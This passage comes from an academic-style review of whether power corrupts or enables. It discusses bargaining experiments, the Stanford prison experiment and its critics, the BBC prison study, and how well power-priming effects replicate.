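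*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. The survey alone could not show that power caused the difference, so it matters that the experiment found the same pattern.

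People who behave alike under constraint can differ once the constraint is gone, as a bargaining experiment by Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) shows. *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* used the ultimatum game, in which an allocator proposes how to divide something and a recipient accepts or rejects the offer. Both get nothing if the recipient rejects it, so an allocator may offer a fair share because she wants to be fair or because she fears rejection.

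The participants were 108 first-year students. They first made nine choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger, such as 500 points each, or 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person. Van Dijk and colleagues classed 65 students as prosocial, because they mostly chose equal shares, and 38 as self-interested, and could not classify the other five.

Each student then acted as allocator and divided 100 chips, worth 0.10 guilders each to the allocator but 0.05 to the recipient. To split the money equally, the allocator had to give the recipient about 67 chips. Half of the allocators were told that the recipient knew about the difference in value, and the other half were told that the recipient did not. An uninformed recipient would think a 50–50 split of the chips was fair.

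| Allocator | Recipient knows the values? | Chips offered | Recipient's money (guilders) | Allocator's money (guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Yes | 59.1 | 2.95 | 4.09 |
| Self-interested | Yes | 57.9 | 2.90 | 4.21 |
| Prosocial | No | 55.6 | 2.78 | 4.44 |
| Self-interested | No | 43.5 | 2.17 | 5.66 |

Prosocial and self-interested allocators' offers differed by about one chip when the recipient knew the values and by twelve when the recipient did not. The gap grew almost entirely because the self-interested allocators cut their offers. The prosocial allocators' small drop could have been chance. Someone who had watched these students bargain only with informed recipients would have thought them all about equally fair.

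The experiment gave allocators an information advantage, not more control over the chips, so it is only indirect evidence about power. It was also a classroom exercise, and the students made their offers before learning that some of them would receive real money. If they had known, self-interested students might have cut their offers further and prosocial students might have been less generous.

### Power without respect

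The wish that power lets people act on may also come from their situation. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) reasoned that people may resent having jobs that others look down on, and that power frees them to act on this resentment. They had in mind jobs such as airport security and processing expense claims, where a person can make things difficult for others but gets little admiration.

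Researchers told 213 undergraduates that they would work with a fellow student, whom they would not meet, in a consulting firm called Grow Inc. Some became the "Idea Producer" and were told that other students admired the role. The rest became the "Worker", who checked for typing errors and did other menial tasks, and were told that students tended to look down on the role. Everyone then chose what the partner would have to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw. In the high-power version, the partner had no control over the participant in return. In the low-power version, the partner could remove the participant from the draw if he disliked the choices.

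Participants had to choose at least one of ten activities. Another 58 students had rated five of these as the most demeaning, including barking like a dog three times and saying "I am filthy" five times. The other five were milder, such as telling a joke or doing five push-ups. The table gives the average number of demeaning activities participants chose, out of five.

| | Respected role (Idea Producer) | Role that others look down on (Worker) |
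|---|---|---|
| High power | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Low power | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |

The two low-power figures are estimates from the paper's other statistics. Men chose 1.01 demeaning activities on average and women 0.72, so the whole sample averaged about 0.85 and the low-power participants about 0.8. Fast and colleagues also report how much the effect of status depended on power, and the size of that result implies that low-power Workers chose slightly fewer demeaning activities than low-power Idea Producers. The difference was not statistically significant.

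Powerful Workers were more demeaning than participants in the other three groups, who did not differ significantly from one another. Power alone therefore did not make people demeaning, which counts against the simplest form of the corruption view. But the gap between powerful Workers and powerful Idea Producers was less than half an activity per person (*d* ≈ 0.4), and the gap between men and women was about two-thirds as large.

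Workers and Idea Producers thought they had similar control over the prize, so feeling more powerful does not explain why the Workers were harsher. Resentment is a plausible explanation, but Fast and colleagues did not measure it. The Workers had also just read that their own role consisted of menial tasks, so they may have thought such tasks were normal in this firm. One of the five "demeaning" activities was counting backwards from 500 in sevens, which a student might assign because it is tedious, without wishing to humiliate anyone.

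In this experiment, the partner could retaliate against a low-power Worker. A low-power Worker may have been just as resentful as a high-power one but too worried about the prize to show it. This fits Emerson's rule, because both kinds of Worker could impose tasks on the partner, but only the low-power Worker depended on the partner's goodwill. Fast and colleagues suggest that flattery, respect or a chance of promotion might make low-status powerholders kinder, but they did not test this.

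### A recipient who cannot refuse

If only fear of retaliation kept powerholders decent, they would treat people worst when those people could not retaliate at all. Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Less power or powerless?* by varying the balance of power between allocator and recipient in a modified ultimatum game.

In a simple version of such a game, an allocator divides €10 and proposes to keep €8. Normally she loses all €8 if the recipient rejects the offer, so she has to consider what the recipient will accept. If a rejection destroyed only a tenth of each share, she would lose 80 cents and could safely offer much less. If a rejection changed nothing, she could keep the whole €10.

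Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators offered less as the balance of power shifted toward them, but offered more again when the recipient was completely powerless. Recipients with no power received more than those with a little power, although a self-interested allocator would offer them the least.

Handgraaf and colleagues explain the rise in offers by a change in how allocators see the situation. When the recipient can still do some damage, an allocator sees the situation as bargaining and considers how little she can get away with offering. If the recipient can do nothing, she thinks instead about what she owes to a person whose outcome is entirely up to her. The researchers' analysis linked the higher offers to feelings of social responsibility.

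Allocators may also have been protecting their self-image. A recipient who could have refused a poor offer shares some of the responsibility for accepting it, even if refusing would have cost the allocator little. An allocator cannot tell herself that a powerless recipient agreed. Both explanations involve a sense of responsibility, but one is about the recipient's need and the other is about blame. An allocator who only wanted to avoid blame might stop being generous if a computer made the final decision, or if she could avoid learning what the recipient got.

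The recipients did not foresee this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do better with it, especially when the alternative was to have none. Their preference was generally reasonable, since offers fell over most of the range as recipients lost power. Offers rose again when recipients had no power at all, but this does not mean that a powerless person gets as much as an equal would.

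Kipnis's supervisors, by contrast, thought less of workers who also could not retaliate. But a supervisor needs output from his workers and may blame them when it is poor, whereas an allocator needs nothing from a powerless recipient. Gruenfeld's research on objectification suggests that this difference matters. The allocator may therefore find it easier to see that the recipient simply wants the money.

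### When powerholders feel responsible

Tost used the bargaining results to build a general account of when powerholders feel responsible, meaning obliged to act for the benefit of others. She distinguishes having power from feeling powerful, and argues that people who feel powerful may just as well feel responsible as free if they notice that others depend on them. Many psychologists have assumed that such people feel free.

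By Emerson's rule, one person's power over another is the other's dependence on them, but powerholders do not always notice that dependence. A manager may think about how much she can get done without thinking about the people whose pay she controls. She may realise that a family relies on her decisions when an employee asks for time off to look after a sick father, or when she meets an employee's children at an office party. Tost expects such encounters to turn a feeling of power into a feeling of responsibility.

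Tost therefore predicts that powerholders will feel more responsible when they really control something that others need than when they merely feel influential. She also expects responsibility to be stronger when the imbalance of power is extreme, in organisations that value cooperation, and among people who tend to focus on others. She expects it to be stronger among women too, because research suggests that they are on average more oriented to other people. Once people feel responsible, she argues, they can consciously overrule the self-centred impulses that power may also bring.

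Some of Tost's evidence comes from decisions about future generations, who are powerless because they can neither refuse an offer nor return a favour. In experiments by Tost, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and others, people with power were more generous to those who would live later, and a sense of responsibility accounted for the effect. Tost also cites interviews about courage in which military officers and executives said that feeling powerful was a key reason they had felt obliged to act for others. Such interviews, however, are likely to collect stories that reflect well on the people who tell them.

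A study by Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2015) suggests that people with less power can remind those with more to consider their interests. When recipients gave powerful allocators candid feedback about whether a division was fair, the allocators adjusted it, although nothing required them to. The feedback may make allocators think about the recipient or worry about their own reputation. Most employees, however, would find it risky to tell a manager that he had been unfair.

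Powerholders can also depend on their subordinates. Tost describes a dean who has the formal power to impose a new initiative but needs the professors to cooperate. Knowing that she depends on them will make her feel less powerful, and she may consult them out of caution. Tost expects powerholders to feel less powerful also when they doubt their own ability or think their subordinates do not accept their right to lead.

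People's ideas about what power is for may also vary between cultures. Tost cites a 2013 study in which Western participants associated power with expansive postures that express independence and entitlement, while East Asian participants did not. If people learn the link between power and freedom, experiments on Western students may reflect what those students have learned to expect of the powerful. This might help explain why Imai did not find Kipnis's effects in Japan, although nobody has tested that directly.

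Tost leaves most of the propositions in her account for others to test. Wei and Jiao's finding that people in higher positions are slightly more inhibited gives it weak support, since their measure includes helping. Tost also has to explain why many supervisors are still selfish even though they deal with their staff every day and must often hear requests. She can answer that other feelings sometimes win, but that answer is only useful if researchers can predict when they will.

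### Whatever goal is active

Ana Guinote argues that power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal is active at the time, a view that covers both the generous and the demeaning cases. The goal may come from a lasting trait, such as a communal orientation, or from the situation, as when people want to get back at those who look down on their job. In Overbeck and Park's experiments, where the task was to answer other people's requests, the powerful participants remembered more about those people.

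On Guinote's account, the same person might use power well and badly on the same day. A headteacher may be patient with a frightened pupil because she wants to help, then bully a supplier because she wants to save money. If goals change with the situation and power strengthens them, powerful people's behaviour could vary more than other people's, whereas Keltner and colleagues predicted it would be more consistent.

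Her account also allows power to improve the behavior of people who are not especially good. When Handgraaf and colleagues made recipients powerless, average offers rose. If an obligation to a helpless person became the allocators' active goal, ordinary students could be generous without unusual concern for others. This result is hard to explain with a version of the amplifier view that refers only to lasting traits, since changing the recipient's power does not change the allocator's character.

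There is also evidence for the corruption view. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with real payments in which leaders had either one follower or three. Leaders with three followers relied less on general principles of right and wrong when they reasoned about moral questions. If power only lets people act on values they already hold, it should not lower the average quality of their moral reasoning. The result is consistent with Guinote's account only if having more followers activates some goal that competes with thinking about principles.

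The result also poses a problem for Tost, since a leader with three followers has more people depending on her. But the number of people who depend on a leader may affect her differently from how completely each one depends on her. Handgraaf and colleagues made a recipient more dependent, while Giurge and colleagues added followers. A leader may think of three followers as a group to manage, whereas an allocator may think of one helpless recipient as an individual. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both the number of followers and each follower's ability to refuse.

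Both views may be partly right. In the example of the ten tasks, power might lead the generous to take five and the selfish three. The gap between them would widen, as the amplifier view predicts, and participants would do less on average, as the corruption view predicts. To find this pattern, a study has to report how power affected the generous participants, as well as whether the two groups differed.

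Even a good experiment cannot separate the two views if the situation gives nearly everyone a selfish goal, such as winning a contest, because both then predict that power will make people behave worse. Guinote's account also cannot be refuted if researchers identify the goal only after seeing what people did, since they can attribute any cruelty to a cruel goal. Fast and colleagues avoided part of this problem by predicting beforehand who would be demeaning, but they did not measure resentment, so they could not show that it was the goal power released.

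The views are hardest to tell apart when power has had time to change what people want. A new manager may begin with a strong moral identity and lose it over ten years of rewarding himself and hearing no objections. Throughout, power might be amplifying the values he holds at the time, even as it makes them worse. Someone who met him only in the tenth year might conclude that power had revealed his selfishness.

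## The Stanford prison experiment and the dispute over it

The best-known evidence that power corrupts comes from an experiment that the social psychologist Philip Zimbardo ran in a basement at Stanford University in August 1971. He paid young men to play guards and prisoners, and within days some of the guards were tormenting the prisoners. Zimbardo concluded that the role of guard, and the power that came with it, had made ordinary students cruel. By 2007, according to *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, he had used the study to explain corporate fraud, military torture, cult behaviour and genocide. His critics now argue, partly from his own recordings, that the guards were doing much of what the researchers had asked of them.

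### Six days in a basement corridor

Prisons may be brutal because brutal people end up in them, as guards or as inmates, or because prisons make people brutal. Observing a real prison can't separate these explanations, just as observing a selfish manager can't show whether the job made them selfish. Zimbardo and two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, therefore built a mock prison and filled it with people who were much alike.

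According to *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1973), 75 men answered a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study of "prison life" that paid $15 a day. The researchers picked the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. One guard dropped out and two prisoners stayed at home in reserve, which left 11 guards and 10 prisoners.

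The day before the prisoners arrived, the guards met Zimbardo, who played the prison's superintendent, and David Jaffe, an undergraduate who played the warden. According to the 1973 report, the researchers told the guards to keep a reasonable degree of order, forbade them to hit anyone, and left the rest to them. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and went home in between. They wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons.

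The prisoners stayed day and night. Palo Alto police officers arrested them at home on a Sunday, without warning. At the mock prison, the staff stripped each man, sprayed him with deodorant as if he had lice, and made him stand naked in the corridor for a while. He then put on a numbered smock with nothing underneath and wore a chain around one ankle.

The first day was fairly quiet. In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* (2018), a reply to his critics, Zimbardo recalls the guards giggling as they urged the prisoners to take the rules seriously. On the second day the prisoners rebelled, and nine guards put the rebellion down. One of them then declared that the prisoners were dangerous, and several guards became much tougher. The first signs of emotional collapse among the prisoners also appeared that day.

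From then on the guards treated sleeping, eating and going to the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. They cancelled the films and reading that the researchers had planned. Roll-calls had taken about ten minutes at first, but the guards stretched some to several hours. The prisoners elected a grievance committee, which achieved little, and when one man refused to eat, the others treated him as a troublemaker.

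After four days, Zimbardo asked five prisoners at a parole hearing whether they would give up their pay to be released. Three said yes. When he told them the staff would have to discuss it, they went back to their cells, although they could have quit.

On the fifth evening Christina Maslach, a psychologist who was dating Zimbardo, saw guards leading hooded and chained prisoners to the toilet. She ran out in tears and told him that she would end their relationship if he didn't come to his senses. That night, three guards made the prisoners act out sex with one another. Zimbardo stopped the study the next morning, after six days of a planned two weeks. The staff had already released five of the ten prisoners, four for depression, crying, rage or acute anxiety and one for a rash that they attributed to stress.

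### The case for blaming the role

Haney and colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power of the role. They had two independent judges code 25 incidents from the videotapes. Guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. The judges saw only one act of help in all the recordings, by one prisoner for another. Personality tests before the study had shown no significant difference between the guards and the prisoners.

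The researchers expected critics to say the guards were only acting, and they granted that demand characteristics must have had some influence. So they looked for moments when the guards thought nobody was watching. Guards often harassed prisoners more on the way to the toilet, out of range of the recording equipment, than in the corridor. One guard paced while the prisoners slept, pounding his baton into his hand. Another kept a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide it from the experimenters because he thought they were too soft.

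This is the best argument in the original report. A student who is cruel only to please the researchers has no reason to hide his cruelty from them. But he might hide it if he believed that the study needed a harsh prison and that the researchers were too squeamish to run one, much as a zealous employee may break his firm's rules because he thinks it will help the firm.

The guards also grew harsher after most prisoners had stopped resisting, so fear of another rebellion doesn't easily explain their later behaviour. But the statistical evidence for this escalation is weak. Haney and colleagues compared two of the first roll-calls with two of the last, and the increases in insults and impersonal forms of address were significant only at the lenient 10% level, so chance alone could produce such a gap up to one time in ten.

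The other figures are also weaker than they look. The researchers filmed about 12 hours of a study that ran for more than 120 hours, mostly choosing dramatic events, so the share of hostile acts on tape is a poor guide to how common they were in an ordinary hour. Haney and colleagues acknowledged this and admitted that they had become less distant and objective than they should have been.

The experimenters' claim that personality mattered little is based on very few people. With 11 guards, a personality score would have to correlate with harshness at about 0.6 or more to reach statistical significance, and most real relations between personality and behaviour are weaker than that. Personality may well have mattered among the prisoners, since those who scored higher on a test of authoritarianism tended to stay in the study longer, with a correlation of 0.90.

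Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third of the guards became far more aggressive than anyone would have expected, while others were tough but fair and a few hardly used their power. This variation is hard to explain if the role alone produced cruelty. The researchers replied that even the mild guards never stopped the others, and that on each shift the most hostile guard took the lead and his colleagues copied him. If so, the 11 guards were closer to three separate tests of what power does, one for each shift, than to 11.

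### What the guards were told

Zimbardo later deposited his papers and recordings in Stanford's archives. The French author Thibault Le Texier went through them and interviewed 15 participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reported that the researchers had given the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners, had not told the guards that they were also subjects, and had collected their data selectively and incompletely. He also found that the study drew heavily on a mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months earlier.

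In their 1973 report, Haney and colleagues partly disclosed that the guards misunderstood their position, mentioning in passing that the guards generally believed the researchers were mainly interested in the prisoners. This changes what the guards' behaviour means, because a man who thinks he is helping to run an experiment on other people may do unpleasant things to them without feeling that the choice is his. Reicher, Haslam and Van Bavel (2018), in *Time to change the story*, say that the researchers effectively treated the guards as research assistants.

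Zimbardo's accounts of the briefing have also changed. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that neither guards nor prisoners had received any specific training in their roles. In his 2018 reply he refers to the "training of guards" and says that exercising power over the prisoners was central to it. In the recording of the orientation, he tells the guards that they could create boredom, frustration and fear. He groups the researchers with the guards when he adds that they could create a sense that "we have total power of the situation, and they have none".

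The most disputed recording is of a conversation between Jaffe and John Mark, a guard who had been holding back. Jaffe told him that every guard had to be "tough", meaning firm and involved, because the experiment depended on the place seeming like a prison. He added that the researchers wanted to show the world what happens when guards behave badly, and that to do so "we have to have Guards who behave that way". Reicher and his co-writers interpret this as an appeal to a worthy cause, since the results would help to make the case for prison reform.

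In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel built an alternative explanation on this evidence, which they call identity leadership. They argue that a role by itself seldom makes people cruel, and that people become cruel when leaders persuade them to identify with a group that has a noble purpose and to believe that the purpose requires harsh acts. Haslam and Reicher had already applied a similar idea in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012) to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks at a researcher's request.

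The tape is good evidence against Zimbardo's original conclusion, because Jaffe would have had no need to ask for toughness if the uniform produced it. It is weaker evidence for identity leadership, because it shows that the staff tried to persuade one guard, but not that the appeal worked on him or that the cruellest guards needed persuading. To establish that leadership caused the cruelty, researchers would need to compare these guards with similar ones whose leaders made no such appeal.

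In an experiment published in 2019, Bartels tested part of the critics' argument by studying how people interpret Zimbardo's briefing. *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, a Scientific American article by critics of the study, reports that Bartels showed the script to new participants almost 50 years after the original study. They expected Zimbardo to be hostile and oppressive, and assumed that he expected the same of them as guards. This makes it hard to maintain that the briefing left the guards free to decide what kind of guards to be. However, the participants only read the script and did not act as guards. The experiment measured what the briefing conveyed, which is an essential step in the critics' argument, but not how much of the cruelty resulted from it.

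### Zimbardo's defence

Zimbardo rejects the charge of fraud. He points out that nobody told the guards to be brutal, that he had banned physical force, and that asking a guard to be firm is mild compared with the pressure real prison officers face from their superiors. The orientation included instructions to frighten and bore prisoners, but not to make them do push-ups with other men standing on their backs or to make them act out sex, so the instructions do not account for everything the guards did.

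The most inventive guard was David Eshelman, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne". He has said that he modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*, and critics take this to mean that he was performing. Zimbardo answers that Eshelman's cruelty grew more inventive each night, and that Eshelman later described himself as a puppeteer who could make prisoners do whatever he chose. That description resembles Kipnis's idea that people who control others come to see themselves as the cause of what the others do. But Eshelman's motives are hard to recover from his later accounts, and a performance may also become more elaborate with practice.

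Jaffe asked the guards to be tough, but according to Zimbardo none of them behaved in a dominant way during the first two shifts, and they changed only after the prisoners rebelled. If this is right, the staff's instructions were not enough to make the guards cruel. The role was not enough either, since the guards had the same uniforms, batons and authority on the first day as on the second. Zimbardo's defence therefore replaces the original explanation with one in which guards became harsh after prisoners fought back.

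Zimbardo also argues that the "good guards" refute the critics, because all the guards had heard the same briefing and only some became cruel. But all the guards also had the same role, so their differing behavior counts equally against his own theory. People differ both in how readily they follow instructions and in how they respond to power, and the study can't separate the two.

One dispute concerns whether Doug Korpi, the first prisoner to leave, faked his breakdown. In a 2018 article on the study, the journalist Ben Blum reported Korpi's claim that he had. Zimbardo replies that Korpi has told several versions over the years, and that in an interview 17 years after the study he called it the most upsetting experience of his life. Zimbardo adds that a researcher who believes a participant is breaking down has to treat the breakdown as real.

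To judge how power affected the guards, it matters less whether Korpi was acting than whether the guards believed him. Haney and colleagues report that none of the guards doubted the prisoners' distress. When the researchers asked why they had gone on harassing the prisoners anyway, most said they were "just playing the role". Their answers don't show whether power had weakened their concern or they had set it aside for the sake of the experiment, though one guard said afterwards that he was struck by how little he had felt for the prisoners.

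Both sides cite a 1979 Australian experiment in which Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams ran mock prisons under several different regimes. Zimbardo quotes their conclusion that hostility in prisons comes mainly from the regime and not from inmates' and officers' personal characteristics. His critics Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam point to one regime in which the researchers trained guards to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions. Both groups behaved far less aggressively under that regime. The two readings are compatible, since the results support Zimbardo's claim that circumstances can matter more than character and also suggest that guards can have authority over prisoners without becoming cruel if the people in charge want something else from them.

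Zimbardo now describes the study as a cautionary tale of what might happen when people underestimate social roles and outside pressure, and says he never meant that guards usually behave as his did. This is much easier to defend than his 1973 claim, but it is too loose to test, because a guard who stays decent would not contradict it.

### People who want to study prison life

The Stanford researchers took care to choose stable men, but they could choose only from those who had replied to the advertisement. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) tested whether its wording mattered by recruiting university students with two advertisements, one that closely followed the original and one that left out the words "prison life". Students who answered the "prison life" advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the wish for some groups to dominate others,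 and lower on empathy and altruism.

This finding can't explain why the guards at Stanford behaved differently from the prisoners, because both groups had answered the same advertisement and the researchers assigned the roles at random. But it may help explain how far the guards went, since people who are somewhat more aggressive than average might behave worse than others given the same authority or instructions. Zimbardo says that none of his participants wanted to be a guard, but they could still have been attracted to the prison setting.

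Carnahan and McFarland never watched their volunteers guard anyone, so it is a guess that the questionnaire scores would predict cruelty. Haney and colleagues also found that their participants' average scores on a general personality test were close to those of other men. They measured authoritarianism and Machiavellianism too, but reported comparisons of those scores only within the group.

### The guards who lost their prison

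In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam built another mock prison in a film studio near London, and the BBC filmed it for television. In *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Reicher and Haslam (2006) say they wanted to find out when people accept an unequal system and when they resist it, not to copy the Stanford study. According to their theory, the social identity approach, people act on a role only if they come to see it as part of who they are.

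| | Stanford, 1971 | BBC, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and prisoners | 11 and 10 | 5 and 9 at the start |
| Who took part | The most stable and mature of 75 volunteers | 15 men from 332 applicants, chosen for low scores on authoritarianism and similar traits |
| Why the guards thought they were guards | Chance | Their reliability, trustworthiness and initiative |
| What the researchers asked of them | To keep order, and to create a sense of powerlessness | To keep the prison running smoothly by whatever non-violent means they chose |
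| Recording | About 12 hours of video, concealed | Continuous, for broadcast |
| What became of the regime | Zimbardo stopped the study on the sixth day | The prisoners overthrew the guards on the sixth day |

The BBC guards had considerable means of controlling the prisoners. They held the keys to the cells and to an isolation cell, ate better food, could watch the prisoners on a surveillance system, and could put a prisoner on bread and water. The researchers had told everyone that one prisoner might be promoted to guard on the third day, and until then several prisoners worked hard to earn it. Once the researchers had made the promotion and ruled out any more, the prisoners began to act together.

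On the fourth day, three prisoners staged a protest over lunch. One threw his plate to the floor, and the others demanded cigarettes and treatment for a blister. The guards couldn't agree whether to punish them or give in, and one guard ended the confrontation by handing over a cigarette. The prisoners celebrated in their cell while the guards argued. Late on the sixth day, prisoners broke out and occupied the guards' quarters, and the regime collapsed.

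Most of the men then agreed to live as a self-governing commune. At first they worked harder than they had under the guards. But a few of the revolt's leaders felt left out and broke the commune's rules, and nobody had worked out what to do about rule-breakers. Four men, three of them former prisoners, proposed a new and much harsher division into guards and prisoners. When the study ended after eight days, the others were losing the will to resist.

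Reicher and Haslam conclude that people turn to tyranny when their groups fail and leave them powerless, and that power alone doesn't make a group tyrannical. Haney and colleagues had suggested something similar about prisoners, whom they expected to leave prison determined never to feel so powerless again.

The guards' failure surprised Reicher and Haslam, who had predicted that they would identify with their privileged position from the start. This makes it less likely that the researchers steered the guards toward weakness. But the guards' identification with their group fell only slightly, and with five men the drop could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that they never took to the role comes mostly from the researchers' observations of what they did and said.

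Zimbardo dismisses the study as reality television. The men knew when they applied that their families and colleagues would see them, and they wore microphones throughout. The researchers made announcements over a loudspeaker, tested everyone daily, ran the competition for promotion and gave participants a booth where they could talk to the camera. One of the prisoners, Philip Bimpson, complained to Zimbardo that the BBC was exploiting the group for entertainment. Reicher and Haslam say in their paper that they designed, ran and analysed the study themselves, while the BBC built the set and filmed.

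The objection about the audience is serious whoever was in charge. Guards at Stanford were often harsher where nobody could record them, and Zhu and colleagues found that power increased helping only when other people could see it. The prospect of looking like bullies on television could have restrained the BBC guards a good deal, but it didn't restrain the four men who proposed the harsher regime, one of whom spoke on camera of making the others toe the line. The screening may have mattered as much, since Reicher and Haslam had deliberately excluded the kind of men who were most likely to volunteer in Carnahan and McFarland's study.

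The BBC study is also weak evidence that control is harmless. By Emerson's rule, the guards had power only as long as the prisoners depended on them. Once the prisoners acted together against guards who could not use force, the guards had keys and uniforms but little control. At Stanford, the prisoners never tried to overpower the guards after their rebellion failed, even though they outnumbered them three to one at roll-calls. The BBC study shows that a title alone doesn't give someone power, but not how secure power would have affected the same guards.

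### Control mixed with other things

Comparing guards with prisoners can't isolate the effect of control. The prisoners lacked control, but they were also hungry, short of sleep and shut in a basement, and unlike the guards, they hadn't been invited to help with the research. Random assignment shows that these differences mattered together, but not which of them did.

The guards had instructions to make the prisoners feel powerless, and at least one guard was told that being tough would serve prison reform. The prisoners resisted on the second day, which gave the guards reason to fear them and to avoid defeat. The prisoners' distress then showed the guards that their methods worked. Kipnis's supervisors faced none of these influences, since their workers were invented and nobody asked the supervisors to be harsh.

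At Stanford, prisoners as well as guards showed contempt for prisoners. When prisoners expressed an opinion of one another, it was uncomplimentary 85% of the time, and Haney and colleagues thought that they had adopted the guards' view of them. The prisoners had no control over one another, yet they could evidently learn to despise each other in a few days. The guards may have learned some of their contempt in the same way, from the smocks, the ID numbers and the humiliations rather than from giving orders.

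Zimbardo himself may be the clearest case of a change that nobody had asked for. He writes that by the fifth day he no longer took in the prisoners' suffering, and that their last trip to the toilet had become an item to tick off on his schedule. His ex-prisoner consultant, Carlo Prescott, had been refused parole many times, but as head of the mock parole board he abused the applicants until some of them cried. Both men had more authority than any guard. But Zimbardo's inattention may also have come from the work of organising shifts, meeting worried parents and dealing with breakdowns. In Overbeck and Park's third experiment, running a court seemed to make judges lose track of people. Zimbardo also tells the story to support a theory he is defending.

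Isolating the effect of control would require giving several groups of guards the same authority, asking only some to be tough, and varying whether the prisoners resisted or showed distress. The Australian researchers did vary what they asked of the guards, and it made a large difference. At Stanford every guard had power over men who suffered and had at first fought back, so the guards' behaviour can't show how they would have treated prisoners who did neither.

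## What brief laboratory manipulations of power can show

The Stanford guards had uniforms, batons, instructions and rebellious prisoners as well as power. Many later experimenters instead used the recall manipulation, in which participants control nobody and only recall a time when they had power. Much of the evidence on the effects of power depends on this method.

### What the recall manipulation changes

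The instructions usually define power as controlling whether other people get something they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. Participants describe what happened in the incident they remember and how they felt. The control group, if there is one, usually writes about something ordinary, such as what they did the day before.

The method is based on the idea that people learn to associate power with certain thoughts, feelings and ways of acting, so remembering one incident brings those associations to mind. A woman who writes about running a restaurant kitchen should then, for a few minutes, approach an unrelated task much as she ran the kitchen.

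To check that the manipulation worked, researchers often ask readers who do not know which group each writer was in to rate how much power each essay expresses. Sturm and Antonakis object that this only confirms that participants followed the instructions. A student can write convincingly about captaining a team while feeling unimportant. Asking participants how powerful they feel reveals the hypothesis if the question comes before the main task, and if it comes afterwards, participants may give the answer that seems to fit. Sturm and Antonakis therefore suggest testing the manipulation on a separate group.

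Essays about power can differ sharply from essays about other things even when the writers' reported feelings do not. In a golf experiment reported in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) asked 73 students to write for three minutes, either about a time they felt powerful over someone or about an interaction from the day before. Readers rated the power in the essays at 5.43 and 1.25 on an eight-point scale. But the students' own ratings of how much they had felt in charge of the situation they described averaged 3.53 and 3.27 on a five-point scale, a gap that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment with 70 students, the gap was larger, 3.94 against 3.23. Even in that experiment, the question was about the remembered situation, not about how powerful the students felt in the laboratory.

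Demand characteristics can also produce a false effect. Suppose Ann writes about managing a shop and Ben writes about his day, and both then say how they would divide a bonus in an imaginary firm. Sturm and Antonakis argue that Ann may want to stay consistent with the manager's story she has begun, while Ben has no such story to continue. If Ann therefore keeps more of the bonus, the researcher would link power with selfishness even though she may have felt no more powerful than Ben.

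This objection is weaker when participants can't easily see the connection, as with the students who had little reason to connect the fan with power. It is strongest for imaginary decisions about power, where a participant can give the expected answer just by ticking a box.

Recall may also change people's mood. Those who remember running a successful event may end up more cheerful than those who remember being at the mercy of a spiteful boss. Researchers can't simply adjust for mood, because approach-inhibition theory holds that power changes behaviour partly by making people feel better, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect they want to measure. A fairer control group would write about an equally pleasant and memorable event in which nobody had power over anyone, such as finishing a long race.

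### How well the effects replicate

Cusack and colleagues followed up a 2012 report that recalling an experience of power improved golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations. The report covered 82 people in all, and the 95% interval for the golf result ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the data were consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

The replicators offered students a sweet for every successful putt. In their first experiment, the power group sank an average of 4.25 putts out of eight and the control group 4.05. The power group happened to contain more men, who putted better than the women, and adjusting for sex reversed the difference (4.1 against 4.3). Cusack and colleagues then doubled the putting distance, and in further experiments used other tasks, such as tracing a drawing seen in a mirror. Across 603 people, the effect of power on motor skill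 was *d* = 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

Putting is very different from devaluing a worker or ignoring someone's distress, so this result does not refute the claim that power changes how people treat others. It does fit the suspicion about demand characteristics, since a participant who wants to please the experimenter can say that speeding is acceptable but can't putt better just by wanting to. It also fits the simpler explanation that power has little effect on putting.

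Psychologists often call the recall manipulation a power prime, which groups it with social priming, where incidental cues supposedly change how people think or act. In a well-known example, people primed with the word "professor" did better on a trivia quiz than people primed with "soccer hooligans". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 such findings. Of the 18 replications with an original author on the team, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction, compared with none of the 52 by independent teams. The average effect was *d* = 0.40 in the first group and 0.002 in the second.

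Original authors may know how to create the right conditions, or they may unintentionally run and analyse their studies in ways that favour the result they expect. Mac Giolla and colleagues think the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in social priming. An effect that only its discoverers can produce is of little use for understanding what power does to managers in general.

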